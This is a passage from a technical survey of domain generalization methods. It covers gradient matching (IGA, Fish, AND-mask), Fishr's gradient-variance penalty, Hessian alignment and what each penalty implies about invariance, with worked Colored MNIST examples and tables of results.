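| Example 2 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, scrambled | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| Example 3, scrambled | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

AND-mask solves both plain problems and fails on both scrambled ones. After scrambling, each weight affects both invariant and spurious inputs, so voting weight by weight can no longer separate them. IGA uses lengths and distances of whole gradients, and scrambling barely changes its results. But its errors are close to ERM's on all four problems, so this comparison gives little evidence that its penalty helps.

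### Later forms of gradient matching

Work from 2025 mostly changes where the matching takes place. In *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue that penalties on the distance or the inner product make the gradients fluctuate between domains, and that putting these penalties into the loss requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Their method first trains on each domain separately and records the paths of the weights. It then searches for a combined update that has a large inner product with the domain gradients while staying near the path that ERM would take. Like the average risk in the Fish objective, this limit on deviation keeps alignment from overriding accuracy.

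*Federated Domain Generalization with Data-free On-server Matching Gradient* (2025) applies the idea to domains that cannot share their data, for example because they belong to different institutions. Each participant sends its gradient to a central server, which does the matching using only these gradients. The method defines features as invariant between two domains if the domains' gradients have a positive inner product. The untrained model of Colored MNIST already meets this criterion, with an inner product of 0.183, although its next training step will rely more on colour than on shape.

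*Moment Alignment* (2025) unifies the methods with an upper bound on how badly a model transfers between domains. One term of the bound depends on the differences between domain gradients, and another on the differences between domain Hessians. IGA and Fish reduce the gradient term, while the paper classes Fishr and CORAL as methods that reduce the Hessian term. According to its theory, aligning both gradients and Hessians is better than aligning either alone. When all domain gradients are zero, the gradient term cannot be reduced further, but the Hessians can still differ.

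## Matching the variance of gradients: Fishr

IGA, Fish and AND-mask all reduce a domain to its average gradient, which hides how much the gradients of individual examples vary. Two domains can have the same average gradient for a weight even if every example in one would push the weight up slightly, while those in the other are split between large increases and large decreases. Fishr, the method of Ramé and colleagues, compares this spread between domains. Its name combines Fish with the Fisher information matrix, a measure of curvature that their theory relies on.

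### From average gradients to their spread

Fishr starts from the gradient of each example's own loss, $g_e^i = \nabla_\theta\,\ell(f_\theta(x_e^i), y_e^i)$. The average of these over the $n_e$ examples of a domain is the domain gradient $g_e$. The gradient variance of the domain is

$$v_e = \frac{1}{n_e-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e}\big(g_e^i - g_e\big)^2,$$

where the square applies entry by entry, so $v_e$ has one entry for each weight. The Fishr penalty is the average squared distance of these vectors from their mean $\bar v$, and it joins the average risk with a penalty weight $\lambda$:

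$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e R_e(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_e \|v_e - \bar v\|^2.$$

For two domains the penalty without $\lambda$ is $\|v_A - v_B\|^2/4$.

In Colored MNIST, a network that uses only colour might give the predicted class a probability of 0.85. If colour is coded as $\pm1$, the gradient for the colour weight is then −0.15 on an image whose colour agrees with the label and 0.85 on an image whose colour contradicts it. The gradient averages −0.05 in domain A and 0.05 in domain B, and its variance is 0.09 in A and 0.16 in B.

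When the average gradient in every domain is zero, IGA's penalty vanishes, but the gradients of individual examples usually still differ, so their variance remains informative. These gradients all vanish only if the network fits every training example perfectly.

### Training with the penalty on the classifier head

Ramé and colleagues usually compute the variances only for the classifier head. One training step then runs as follows:

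1. Draw a batch from each training domain, compute the predictions, and average the domains' risks.
2. For each domain, compute the gradient of every example's loss with respect to the head's weights, and take the variance of these gradients over the batch. Blend it into a moving average from earlier steps, which matters most when batches are small.
3. If the warm-up period is over, add $\lambda$ times the penalty to the average risk. Before that, training is plain ERM, so that the network first learns useful features.
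4. Update the whole network by gradient descent on the total.

The penalty affects the featurizer too, because the head's gradients depend on the features.

Fishr penalizes only the head's gradients, mainly for practical reasons. A ResNet-50 has too many weights to store a separate gradient for each example on the hardware used. A penalty on all weights was also expected to be dominated by the featurizer, which has far more weights than the head.

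On PACS, which has seven classes, the head has 14,343 weights, and Fishr used 0.2% more memory and 2.7% more training time than ERM. On DomainNet, an image dataset with 345 classes, the head has 706,905 weights, and Fishr used 7.0% more memory and 6.5% more training time. BackPACK, an add-on to the PyTorch library, computes the per-example gradients in almost no extra time. Fish's training time is roughly ERM's multiplied by the number of training domains.

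Fishr ignores the covariances between different weights. On DomainNet the full covariance matrix of the head's gradients would have about 500 billion entries.

### The link to V-REx

For a binary classifier, the head's gradients are simple enough to show what Fishr compares. Let $\hat y$ be the predicted probability of label 1, $y$ the true label (0 or 1), $z_k$ the features, $w_k$ their weights and $b$ the bias, the constant that the head adds to its output. With cross-entropy loss, the derivatives for one example are

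$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b} = \hat y - y, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_k} = (\hat y - y)\,z_k.$$

The uncentred variance is the average of the squared gradients, without first subtracting their mean. For the two kinds of weight it is

$$\frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i (\hat y_e^i - y_e^i)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{n_e}\sum_i (\hat y_e^i - y_e^i)^2\,(z_{e,k}^i)^2.$$

The bias entry is the domain's mean squared error, so matching it across domains is V-REx with squared error in place of cross-entropy. Each weight entry is the same error with every example weighted by the square of one feature, which is why Ramé and colleagues call Fishr a "feature-adaptive version of V-REx". If a feature is either 0 or 1, its entry counts only the errors on examples that have the feature. The entry also rises with the share of such examples, so it can differ between two domains even if the model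 is equally accurate on those examples in both.

In Colored MNIST, the colour-only predictor with probability 0.85 has these mean squared errors:

$$\text{A: } 0.9\times0.15^2 + 0.1\times0.85^2 = 0.0925, \qquad \text{B: } 0.8\times0.15^2 + 0.2\times0.85^2 = 0.1625.$$

A shape-only predictor with probability 0.75 has a mean squared error of $0.75\times0.25^2 + 0.25\times0.75^2 = 0.1875$ in both domains. If the head has a bias and one weight each for shape and colour, coded as $\pm1$, every squared feature is 1, so all three entries of the uncentred gradient variance equal the mean squared error. The colour rule's error differs by 0.07 between the domains, so its uncentred penalty is $3\times0.07^2/4 \approx 0.0037$, while the shape rule's is zero. The colour rule's average cross-entropy is 0.14 lower, so the shape rule has the lower objective when $\lambda$ exceeds about 38.

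As with V-REx, a less confident colour rule has a smaller penalty. When the rule predicts with probability $q$, the two mean squared errors differ by $0.1(2q-1)$, which shrinks to zero as $q$ approaches one half.

Fishr's own penalty uses centred variances, and a colour-only network cannot shrink the gap between these by hedging. The gradient for its colour weight takes just two values, always exactly 1 apart, so the centred variance is 0.09 in A and 0.16 in B at any confidence. However, the shape rule no longer has zero penalty if the head still receives colour. The variance for the unused colour weight is then 0.0975 in A and 0.1369 in B, because the potential gain from using colour differs between the domains. The penalty reaches zero only when the featurizer stops passing on colour.

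Centred and uncentred variances are equal when each domain's average gradient is zero. Ramé and colleagues report that the two versions perform similarly. On Colored MNIST, both reached 69.5% accuracy on the held-out domain when the penalty covered the head, but when it covered only the featurizer, the centred version reached 73.8% and the uncentred one 69.1%.

### Inconsistent loss landscapes

The second justification for Fishr concerns the shape of the loss around the trained weights. It starts from a score that Parascandolo and colleagues introduced with AND-mask. Suppose training ends at weights $\theta^*$. For a domain A, let $N_A^\epsilon$ be all the weights reachable from $\theta^*$ along a path on which A's risk stays within $\epsilon$ of its value at $\theta^*$. The inconsistency score is

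$$\mathcal{I}^\epsilon(\theta^*) = \max_{(A,B)}\;\max_{\theta\in N_A^\epsilon}\; |R_B(\theta) - R_A(\theta^*)|.$$

The score is high if some change to the weights barely affects the risk in one domain but raises it sharply in another. Parascandolo and colleagues regard such weights as a patchwork of separate solutions that may not carry over to a new domain.

Proposition 1 in *Fishr* rewrites the score in terms of risks and Hessians. It rests on a "quadratic bowl" assumption, which requires that $\theta^*$ is a minimum in every training domain and that each domain's risk near it is

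$$R_e(\theta) = R_e(\theta^*) + \tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top H_e(\theta-\theta^*),$$

with a positive definite Hessian $H_e$, so that the risk rises in every direction. Write $\Delta = \theta - \theta^*$. For small $\epsilon$ the score then equals

$$\max_{(A,B)}\Big(R_B(\theta^*) - R_A(\theta^*) + \max_{\frac12\Delta^\top H_A\Delta\,\le\,\epsilon}\tfrac12\Delta^\top H_B\Delta\Big).$$

The proof has two steps. First, when A's risk is bowl-shaped, the straight line from $\theta^*$ to any point where that risk has risen by at most $\epsilon$ stays within the set of such points, so $N_A^\epsilon$ is the ellipsoid in the inner maximum. Second, the absolute value can be dropped because, for small enough $\epsilon$, the pair with the highest score has B as the domain with the higher (or equal) risk.

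The first part of the result is the risk gap. With two domains, V-REx penalizes the square of this gap. Parascandolo and colleagues assumed that both risks were zero, so their result had only the second part. If the Hessians are diagonal, with entries $h_i^A$ and $h_i^B$, the second part is $\epsilon\,\max_i h_i^B/h_i^A$. Suppose a weight has curvature 0.1 in A and 10 in B, and $\epsilon = 0.01$. Moving this weight by 0.45 raises A's risk by 0.01 and B's risk by 1. Making the Hessians equal reduces the ratio to 1.

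The assumption that the domains share a minimum is strong. In Colored MNIST, no single weight on colour is optimal in both training domains, so the proposition does not apply to the ERM solution. It applies to a network whose featurizer passes on only shape, but such a network already has the same risk and curvature in A and B.

### From the Hessian to the gradient variance

Computing Hessians during training is expensive, so Ramé and colleagues use the gradient variance as a substitute. The argument takes four steps:

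1. The Hessian is close to the true Fisher information matrix. This matrix averages the products $g g^\top$ of per-example gradients, with labels drawn at random from the model's own predictions.
2. The true Fisher matrix is close to the empirical Fisher matrix, which uses the actual labels from the data instead.
3. The empirical Fisher matrix equals the uncentred gradient covariance, and therefore the centred one wherever the average gradient is zero.
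4. The diagonal of the covariance, which is the gradient variance, captures most of what matters.

The second step is the weakest, and Ramé and colleagues concede that theory does not fully justify it. It holds only under strong assumptions, in particular that the model's predicted probabilities converge to the true probabilities of the labels. They give up theoretical guarantees for speed.

Earlier work on optimization had criticized the substitution. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), the empirical Fisher matrix is considerably less useful than the true one as a measure of curvature. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) argues that it does not generally capture second-order information and that the conditions under which it would are unlikely to hold in practice.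 *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) describes it as a popular approximation that takes little compute but differs from the true Fisher matrix.

Colored MNIST shows how much this step can matter. For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, the first step is exact, and the Hessian and the true Fisher matrix both have the bias entry $\hat y(1-\hat y)$, averaged over the examples. For the colour rule with probability 0.85, this entry is 0.1275 in both domains, whereas the empirical Fisher entry is 0.0925 in A and 0.1625 in B. The whole difference that Fishr penalizes at this entry is therefore approximation error. The variance and the curvature agree only where the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies. A penalty on the exact curvature would be zero at this entry, so the poor approximation is useful for this task.

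Ramé and colleagues support the approximation with measurements on Colored MNIST. At the end of ERM training, the cosine similarity between the Hessian diagonal and the gradient variances was above 0.9999 for the head and above 0.996 for the whole network in each training domain. But cosine similarity ignores scale. In the example above, the uncentred variances and the Hessian diagonal have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 in each domain, even though the variances are 27% too small in A and 27% too large in B. So high similarity within each domain doesn't establish that matching the variances also matches the curvature.

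A second measurement compared the gaps between the two training domains for the trained networks:

| Squared gap between A and B | ERM | Fishr |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient variances | 1.6 | 0.000041 |
| Risks | 0.010 | 0.0000038 |
| Hessian diagonals | 0.29 | 0.00027 |

This is better evidence, because the penalty closed all three gaps although it acts directly only on the gap in gradient variance. During training, the gaps in risk and in the Hessians narrowed soon after the penalty took effect, while under ERM the Hessian gap kept growing. However, a network that stops using colour has similar risks and Hessians in A and B for that reason alone. The measurements therefore fit both the curvature account and the simpler one, in which Fishr works as a version of V-REx.

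The paper also gives a reason to match variances throughout training, not only at the end. The gradient covariance is closely related to the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that determines which patterns a very wide network learns first. If the covariances are similar across domains, the network should learn similar patterns at similar speeds in each domain, making it less likely to fit one domain early through a shortcut.

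### Results on Colored MNIST

Ramé and colleagues tested Fishr with the network and hyperparameters of the original IRM experiment and replaced only the penalty. The penalty weight rises to about 91,000 at epoch 190 of 501. They ran a second version of the task without label flips, in which shape determines the label completely. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in percent, with the three variants of Fishr named after the weights that the penalty covers:

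| Method | Training domains | Held-out domain | Held-out, in greyscale | Held-out, no label flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 91.8 |
| IRM | 71.0 | 65.6 | 66.1 | 82.2 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 68.6 | 95.3 |
| Fishr, all weights | 69.6 | 71.2 | 70.2 | 93.6 |
| Fishr, head only | 71.0 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 95.3 |
| Fishr, featurizer only | 65.6 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 93.5 |

With label flips, all three variants of Fishr beat IRM and V-REx on the held-out domain. The highest accuracy, 73.8%, is less impressive than it looks, because the featurizer-only network that reached it does not ignore colour. A network that ignored colour would be about equally accurate on the training domains, the held-out domain and greyscale images. The featurizer-only network is less accurate on the training domains than on greyscale images and more accurate on the held-out domain, so it must use colour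 slightly in the opposite direction to the training data. This helps only because the held-out domain reverses the colours. The head-only variant has nearly equal accuracy on all three and is the closest to ignoring colour.

Without label flips, IRM does worse than ERM, which Ramé and colleagues attribute to a known weakness of IRM when the invariant feature predicts the label perfectly. V-REx and head-only Fishr have the same accuracy on the held-out domain and on greyscale images, and their training accuracies differ by 0.1 points, as expected from such closely related penalties. Matching the full covariance of the head's gradients instead of only the variances changed little. With label flips, it gave 69.1% on the held-out domain, compared with 69.5% for matching variances.

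Fishr also reached 93% training and test accuracy on the linear example with four binary features that Shi and colleagues designed for Fish. When only feature 1 is on, its model predicts class 1 with log-odds of 1.4, while Fish's model is nearly undecided. The printed weights suggest that Fishr did not succeed by reaching the optimum of its objective. If the outputs are log-odds, Fishr's model has an average loss of about 0.37, compared with 0.12 for ERM's model, which also has the smaller Fishr penalty. ERM's solution therefore has the lower Fishr objective at every penalty weight, so the penalty must have changed the result by slowing the growth of the weights on features 2 and 3 during training.

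### Aligning Hessians directly

If matching curvature is what helps, matching the Hessians directly should work at least as well as matching the gradient variance. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (Hemati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical basis for matching Hessians. It uses a "transfer measure" based on excess loss, which is a classifier's loss minus the best achievable loss in the same domain. The measure is the largest amount by which the excess loss of a classifier that is near-optimal on the source domain can be higher in the target domain than in the source.

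They assume that source and target have the same optimal head $\theta^*$ and that the loss is strongly convex in the head's weights. All near-optimal source classifiers then lie within some distance $r$ of $\theta^*$. Because the gradients are zero at $\theta^*$, a second-order expansion leaves only the difference between the Hessians:

$$T(S\,\|\,T) \le \tfrac12\, r^2\,\|H_T - H_S\|_2 + o(r^2).$$

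These methods align the Hessians of the training domains with one another because the target is unknown. *Moment Alignment* later gave a bound that does not need a shared optimum, but the bound has extra terms and assumes that the target is a mixture of the training domains. The held-out domain of Colored MNIST is not such a mixture, so the bound gives no guarantee there.

Hemati and colleagues also worked out what the derivatives of a linear softmax head contain. The gradient entries are the errors $\hat y_p - y_p$ for each class $p$, alone and multiplied by the features. The Hessian entries are products of predicted probabilities, alone or multiplied by one or two features, and the true label does not appear in them. Matching only the head's Hessians is therefore as blind to a change in the meaning of colour as CORAL is, and Hemati and colleagues indeed explain CORAL's success as approximate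 Hessian alignment. Both of their methods add a penalty on gradient means, which does use the labels:

- The Hessian-gradient product method (HGP) matches $H_e g_e$ across domains. It needs one extra backward pass but not the Hessian itself. Its weakness is that the product goes to zero with the gradient as training converges.
- Hutchinson's method matches the diagonals of the Hessians. It estimates each diagonal as the average of $r\odot(H_e r)$ over 100 random vectors $r$ with entries $\pm1$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This remains informative at convergence but is slower, and in a timing test on Colored MNIST it took about 2.5 times as long as Fishr.

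They tested both on Colored MNIST with the IRM settings, and on an imbalanced version in which each training domain has 95% of its images from one class:

| Method | Training domains | Held-out domain | Held-out domain, imbalanced version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 86.4 | 14.0 | 16.7 |
| V-REx | 71.7 | 67.2 | 35.1 |
| Fishr | 71.0 | 69.5 | 35.5 |
| HGP | 71.0 | 69.4 | 30.0 |
| Hutchinson | 61.7 | 74.0 | 47.7 |

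Hutchinson's method has the best held-out accuracy in both versions. In the balanced version, however, it was 12 points less accurate on the training domains than on the held-out one. It used colour in reverse, as featurizer-only Fishr did, but more strongly. Its advantage is clearer in the imbalanced version, although its accuracy of 47.7% is still below chance.

Hemati and colleagues also found that the distance between the Hessians dropped and the held-out accuracy rose at the step where the penalties reached full strength. Both penalties took effect at that step with equal weights, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed. In an ablation on PACS with sketches held out, accuracy was 81.4% with both penalties, 79.4% with the Hessian penalty alone and 77.0% with the gradient penalty alone. This is consistent with the Hessian penalty ignoring labels, because sketches differ from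 photographs mainly in appearance.

The method in *Moment Alignment*, Closed-Form Moment Alignment (CMA), avoids estimation by using the exact formula for the head's Hessian. The authors compared it with Fishr on frozen features from pretrained networks, which they first transformed so that one head would be optimal in every domain, as the theory requires. Only the head was left to train. The datasets were Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate logically. These are the accuracies on the group that each model classified worst, averaged over five runs:

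| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6 | 72.2 | 68.8 |
| CORAL | 84.9 | 73.0 | 68.7 |
| Fishr | 86.1 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| CMA | 86.2 | 74.2 | 69.7 |

Matching exact Hessians, as CMA does, did not consistently beat matching gradient variances with Fishr. The two were level on Waterbirds. Fishr was ahead on MultiNLI by less than two points, with standard errors of up to 1.2. On CelebA, Fishr fell below ERM while CMA improved on it. The CMA paper does not claim that its method surpasses existing ones. Exact Hessians also take a lot of memory when there are many classes. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes, the faster version of CMA needed about 75 gigabytes, and a slower version needed under 14.

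Low curvature may not by itself indicate a good solution, although many training methods that seek flat minima assume it does. *Flatness and Gradient Alignment Are Both Necessary* (2026) constructs a linear example with two domains, in which one feature has the same relation to the target in both and the other feature's relation reverses. The curvature is 2.5 times higher along the invariant feature than along the spurious one. Searching for flat solutions within one domain leads almost entirely to the spurious feature, with opposite signs in the two domains, whereas requiring the gradients to agree finds the shared direction. An off-diagonal entry of the Hessian also changes sign between the domains, which a penalty on Hessian diagonals alone would not detect. Ramé and colleagues measured a similar pattern on Colored MNIST, where ERM ended in a flatter region and relied on colour, while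 Fishr ended in a sharper one and relied on shape.

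## What each penalty implies about invariance

As its weight grows without limit, a cross-domain penalty becomes an exact constraint. V-REx then allows only models with equal risks across domains, CORAL only models with equal feature means and covariances, and IGA only models with equal gradients. These constraints differ from invariance, which requires the distribution of the label given the predictor's features, $P_e(Y\mid\Phi(X))$, to be the same in every domain. A penalty can therefore allow a predictor that relies on spurious features, or rule out one that relies only on stable features.

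### The conditions side by side

In the table, $m$ is the number of training domains, $d$ the number of features that reach the classifier head, and $p$ the number of weights in the head, including biases.

| Condition | Uses labels | Equations from $m$ domains | Wrongly accepts | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx: equal risks | Yes | $m-1$ | Any rule that is equally bad in every training domain | The correct rule, if labels are noisier in one domain |
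| CORAL: equal feature means and covariances | No | $(m-1)\,d(d+3)/2$ | Colour alone in Colored MNIST | Features that predict the class, if class shares differ |
| IGA: equal average gradients | Yes | $(m-1)\,p$ | Spurious rules that are optimal in every training domain | The correct rule, while the head still receives a spurious feature |
| Fishr: equal gradient variances | Yes | $(m-1)\,p$ | Spurious features that balance each other | The correct rule, if labels are noisier in one domain |
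| IRM: zero head gradient in every domain | Yes | $m\,p$ | Combinations of spurious features, if domains are few | The correct rule, if label noise changes the class probabilities |
| IRMv1 with a single scaling factor | Yes | $m$ | The same, and more | The same |

Fish has no row because its reward for a larger inner product has no natural zero and so sets no equality condition.

The number of equations varies widely between penalties. With three training domains from PACS and a ResNet-50, which passes 2,048 features to the head, V-REx imposes 2 equations, IGA and Fishr on the head impose 28,686 each, and CORAL with means imposes about 4.2 million. Having more equations does not make a condition more reliable. In Colored MNIST, the single V-REx equation rules out predicting from colour alone, while a network that uses only colour satisfies every CORAL equation.

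### Where equal gradients give IRM's condition

Once training has fitted the head to the pooled data, the gradients of the domain risks with respect to the head's weights average to zero. If these gradients are also equal across domains, each one is zero. With cross-entropy loss, a domain's risk is convex in the weights of a linear head, so a zero gradient means that the head is optimal in that domain. The same head is then optimal in all training domains, as IRM requires.

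An identity shows how the penalties relate away from this point:

$$\frac1m\sum_e \|g_e\|^2 = \frac1m\sum_e \|g_e-\bar g\|^2 + \|\bar g\|^2.$$

The left side is the IRM penalty for a head with many weights, as written in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020). The first term on the right is the IGA penalty, so the two penalties are equal when $\bar g = 0$. In that case, Fish's average inner product over pairs of domains is $-\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_e\|g_e\|^2$, which is never positive and is zero only when every $g_e = 0$, which is IRM's condition.

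The link between equal gradients and invariance depends on the average gradient being zero. In Koyama and Yamaguchi's linear example, the domain gradients were equal but nonzero at $2X_1$, while the causal rule was $X_1$. IRMv1 also departs from the full condition. Its derivative for scaling the output up or down equals the inner product of $g_e$ with the head's weights, so it is zero whenever the two are perpendicular, even if $g_e$ is large.

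### Two spurious features that balance

An example with two spurious features shows how many of these conditions can hold at once for a bad predictor. Each of the two labels, coded as $y=\pm1$, makes up half the examples. Colour $c=\pm1$ agrees with the label 90% of the time in domain A and 80% in domain B. Texture $t=\pm1$ does the reverse, with 80% in A and 90% in B. Given the label, the two are independent:

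| Which features agree with the label | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Colour only | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Texture only | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Neither | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the pooled data, the odds that the label matches colour and texture are 36 to 1 when the two agree, and both labels are equally likely when they disagree. The best pooled classifier therefore gives label 1 log-odds of $1.79\,(c+t)$, where 1.79 is $\ln 6$. Its cross-entropy is 0.272 in each domain, and its error rate is 15%.

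The two domain gradients, with one entry for colour and one for texture, are

$$g_A = (-0.05,\ 0.05), \qquad g_B = (0.05,\ -0.05).$$

Domain A would put more weight on colour, and domain B more on texture. The penalties at this classifier are:

| Penalty | Value | Nonzero? |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | Risks of 0.272 in both domains | No |
| CORAL, MMD, DANN | Identical joint distribution of colour and texture | No |
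| Fishr, centred or uncentred | Equal variances for every weight | No |
| Differences between head Hessians | Equal matrices | No |
| IRMv1 with a single scaling factor | Derivative of 0 in each domain | No |
| IRM on the whole head | Squared gradient length of 0.005 in each domain | Yes |
| IGA | 0.005 | Yes |
| Fish | Inner product of −0.005 | Yes |
| C-DANN | Average colour within label 1 of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B | Yes |

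The IRMv1 penalty is zero because the head's weights, (1.79, 1.79), are perpendicular to both gradients. Fishr uses labels, but it squares each example's gradient, which removes the sign that matters here. Matching the full gradient covariance matrix would not help either, because it is also the same in both domains.

For V-REx and Fishr, and for CORAL if the head sees only colour and texture, the ERM solution has the lowest possible average risk and zero penalty, so no penalty weight can change it. Adding a shape feature that is right 75% of the time in every domain doesn't prevent the failure. The ERM solution then follows colour and texture when they agree and shape when they don't, which makes it 91.5% accurate in both training domains. Its risks and gradient variances are still equal across those domains. In a held-out domain where colour and texture each agree with the label only 10%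 of the time, its accuracy is 14.5%.

The IGA penalty is positive, but changing the head alone cannot reduce it. As in the derivation for Fishr, $g_e$ is the average of the prediction error times the features, $(\hat y-y)\,z$, with labels coded as 0 and 1. (*Moment Alignment* calls this general correspondence between head derivatives and feature moments a duality.) For any given head, the average of $\hat y z$ depends only on the distribution of the features, which is the same in A and B. It therefore cancels in the gap $g_A - g_B$, which is $(-0.1, 0.1)$ for every choice of head weights.

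A featurizer that passes on the sum $c+t$ as one feature removes the gap without changing the predictions or the risk. The head's gradient becomes zero in both domains, so IGA on the head, Fish on the head and IRM on the whole head do not penalize the spurious rule. A penalty on all the network's weights remains positive, because the featurizer's weights for colour and texture still have opposite gradients in the two domains. Restricting IGA to the head improved its accuracy on OfficeHome, but it also allows this failure.

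AND-mask responds to the conflicting signs, but too weakly to make the model predict differently from ERM's. Under plain gradient descent from zero, both weights rise together to 1.13, where the domains' gradients start to have opposite signs, and the mask freezes the weights there. The resulting model is less confident than ERM's.

### When the correct predictor fails the test

The reverse error needs only one input. Let $Y = X + \text{noise}$, where $X$ has variance 1 in both domains and the noise has variance 1 in A and 4 in B. The correct predictor, $X$ itself, has squared-error risks of 1 and 4. Here is how the conditions treat it:

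- V-REx rejects it, with a risk variance of $3^2/4 = 2.25$.
- Fishr rejects it too. The gradient for the single coefficient has a variance of 4 in A and 16 in B.
- IGA and IRM accept it, since both domain gradients are zero.
- CORAL accepts it, since $X$ has the same distribution in both domains.

The mistake is harmless in this small model because changing the coefficient raises both risks equally and leaves the V-REx and Fishr penalties unchanged. It does harm when the model can use a second feature to equalize the risks. In the linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues, V-REx dropped the causal feature for this reason.

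Unequal losses across domains do not make IRM reject a predictor, but *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* points out that they can still lead it to a poor choice. IRM chooses the invariant predictor with the lowest average training loss, and when losses vary between domains, that predictor may do worse than another invariant one in a new domain.

IRM loses its advantage when the label is binary. Noise in a binary label changes the label's probability, so no rule based on shape can give correct probabilities in two domains with different noise. In the variant of Colored MNIST on which V-REx failed, the label disagrees with shape 25% of the time in A and 15% in B. The best log-odds for shape are 1.10 in A and 1.73 in B, so no single head is optimal in both. The best pooled head gives probability 0.8 to the label that matches the shape, and the gradients for its weight are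 0.05 in A and −0.05 in B. IRM, IGA, V-REx and Fishr penalize this rule, even though it predicts the best class that shape allows in both domains. CORAL does not penalize it because CORAL does not use the labels.

### What a few domains can identify

The colour-and-texture example has two training domains and two spurious features. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that IRM fails on it because these numbers are equal. In their model, the label $y$ is $\pm1$ and two groups of Gaussian features depend on it. The invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every domain. The environmental features have mean $y\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, which change with the domain. The learner sees a fixed function of all the features and has unlimited data from each domain.

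When that function is linear and there are more training domains than environmental dimensions, every linear featurizer that satisfies IRM's condition with a nonzero head uses only the invariant features, barring coincidences. With as many domains as dimensions or fewer, and linearly independent means $\mu_e$, some linear featurizer satisfies the condition while using environmental features, and it has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

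The construction explains the counting. Look for a direction $u$ of length 1 along which

$$u\cdot\mu_e = k\,\sigma_e^2$$

in every domain, for one constant $k$. Each domain adds one linear equation, and $u$ has as many unknowns as there are environmental dimensions, so a solution exists while domains are few. Along $u$, the feature has mean $y k\sigma_e^2$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$. The best weight for separating the labels is twice the mean divided by the variance, which is $2k$ in every domain. A feature whose distribution changes between domains thus has the same optimal head in all of them.

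A predictor that satisfies IRM's condition may even use only environmental features. Such a predictor beats the invariant one in every training domain where its signal-to-noise ratio, $k\sigma_e$, exceeds that of the invariant features, given a small additional condition on the class shares.

V-REx has the same weakness. If the variance $\sigma_e^2$ is the same in all domains, the feature along $u$ has the same distribution given the label in each one, so the risks are equal and V-REx selects the environmental predictor at any penalty weight. If the variances differ, choosing $u$ so that $u\cdot\mu_e = k\sigma_e$ makes the error rates equal. The theorem for linear models in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* avoids this problem only by requiring three interventions on every input.

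These requirements are demanding for real benchmarks. With three training domains, as on PACS, the linear guarantee covers at most two environmental dimensions. A domain beyond the threshold may also add very little. Suppose the colour-and-texture example gains a third domain in which both features agree with the label 85% of the time. The balanced classifier's error rate there is again 15%, and its cross-entropy rises only from 0.272 to 0.278. If both features agree 70% of the time, the error rate doubles to 30%, which gives the penalty a much larger difference between domains to reduce.

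More domains may not suffice when the data are a nonlinear function of the features. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a network that behaves in two different ways:

1. Close to the environmental means of the training domains, it passes on only the invariant features.
2. Everywhere else, it passes on all features to the head that ERM would choose.

A network can behave invariantly near the training domains' environmental means and like ERM farther away. In many dimensions, nearly all training examples lie close to those means. With 1,000 environmental dimensions and a suitable radius, less than one ten-trillionth of the training data lies outside that radius. The network therefore looks invariant in training, and both the IRM penalty and the risk variance are close to zero. In a new domain whose mean lies moderately far from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the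 radius, so the network behaves like ERM. Under further assumptions, its error exceeds 97% when the environmental features reverse their relation to the label.

This result shows which solutions the objective favours, but not that gradient descent would find such a network. In the Colored MNIST experiments, networks trained with IRM and V-REx did learn mostly shape. But the result does mean that a penalty near zero on the training domains is not enough to show that a network has dropped its spurious features.

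### A causal reading of the conditions

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) find a similar limitation in *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* by asking what properties a good predictor must have. In their model, an image arises from core factors, such as the animal, and non-core factors, such as the background, but its label depends only on the core factors. Domains differ in how the factors combine, but the rules that produce the image and the label are the same in every domain. A predictor is causal-invariant if its output never changes when an image's non-core factors change.

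The loss of such a predictor depends only on which core factors are common in a domain. If their distribution is the same everywhere, several things follow:

- The risks are equal, which is the condition of V-REx.
- The feature distributions are equal if the featurizer itself ignores the non-core factors. This is the condition of CORAL and DANN.
- The same head is optimal in every domain, provided the factors determine the image exactly. This is IRM's condition.
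- The domain gradients are equal, but only if the predictor is "strongly" causal-invariant. All predictors with nearby weights must then ignore the non-core factors too.

Because of the last requirement, IGA penalizes the best shape rule in Colored MNIST if the head still receives colour. That rule ignores colour, but a slight change to its colour weight would make it use colour.

In each case, an invariant predictor implies that the penalized statistic matches across domains. Zhang and colleagues state that these matching conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and present the methods as a hope that enforcing the conditions will encourage it. Even their necessity depends on the domains sharing the same distribution of core factors. If one hospital treats more severe cases than another, a causal-invariant diagnostic model can have unequal risks and unequal features. For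 C-DANN, Zhang and colleagues instead allow class shares to differ across domains, but assume that the distribution of core factors within each class stays the same.

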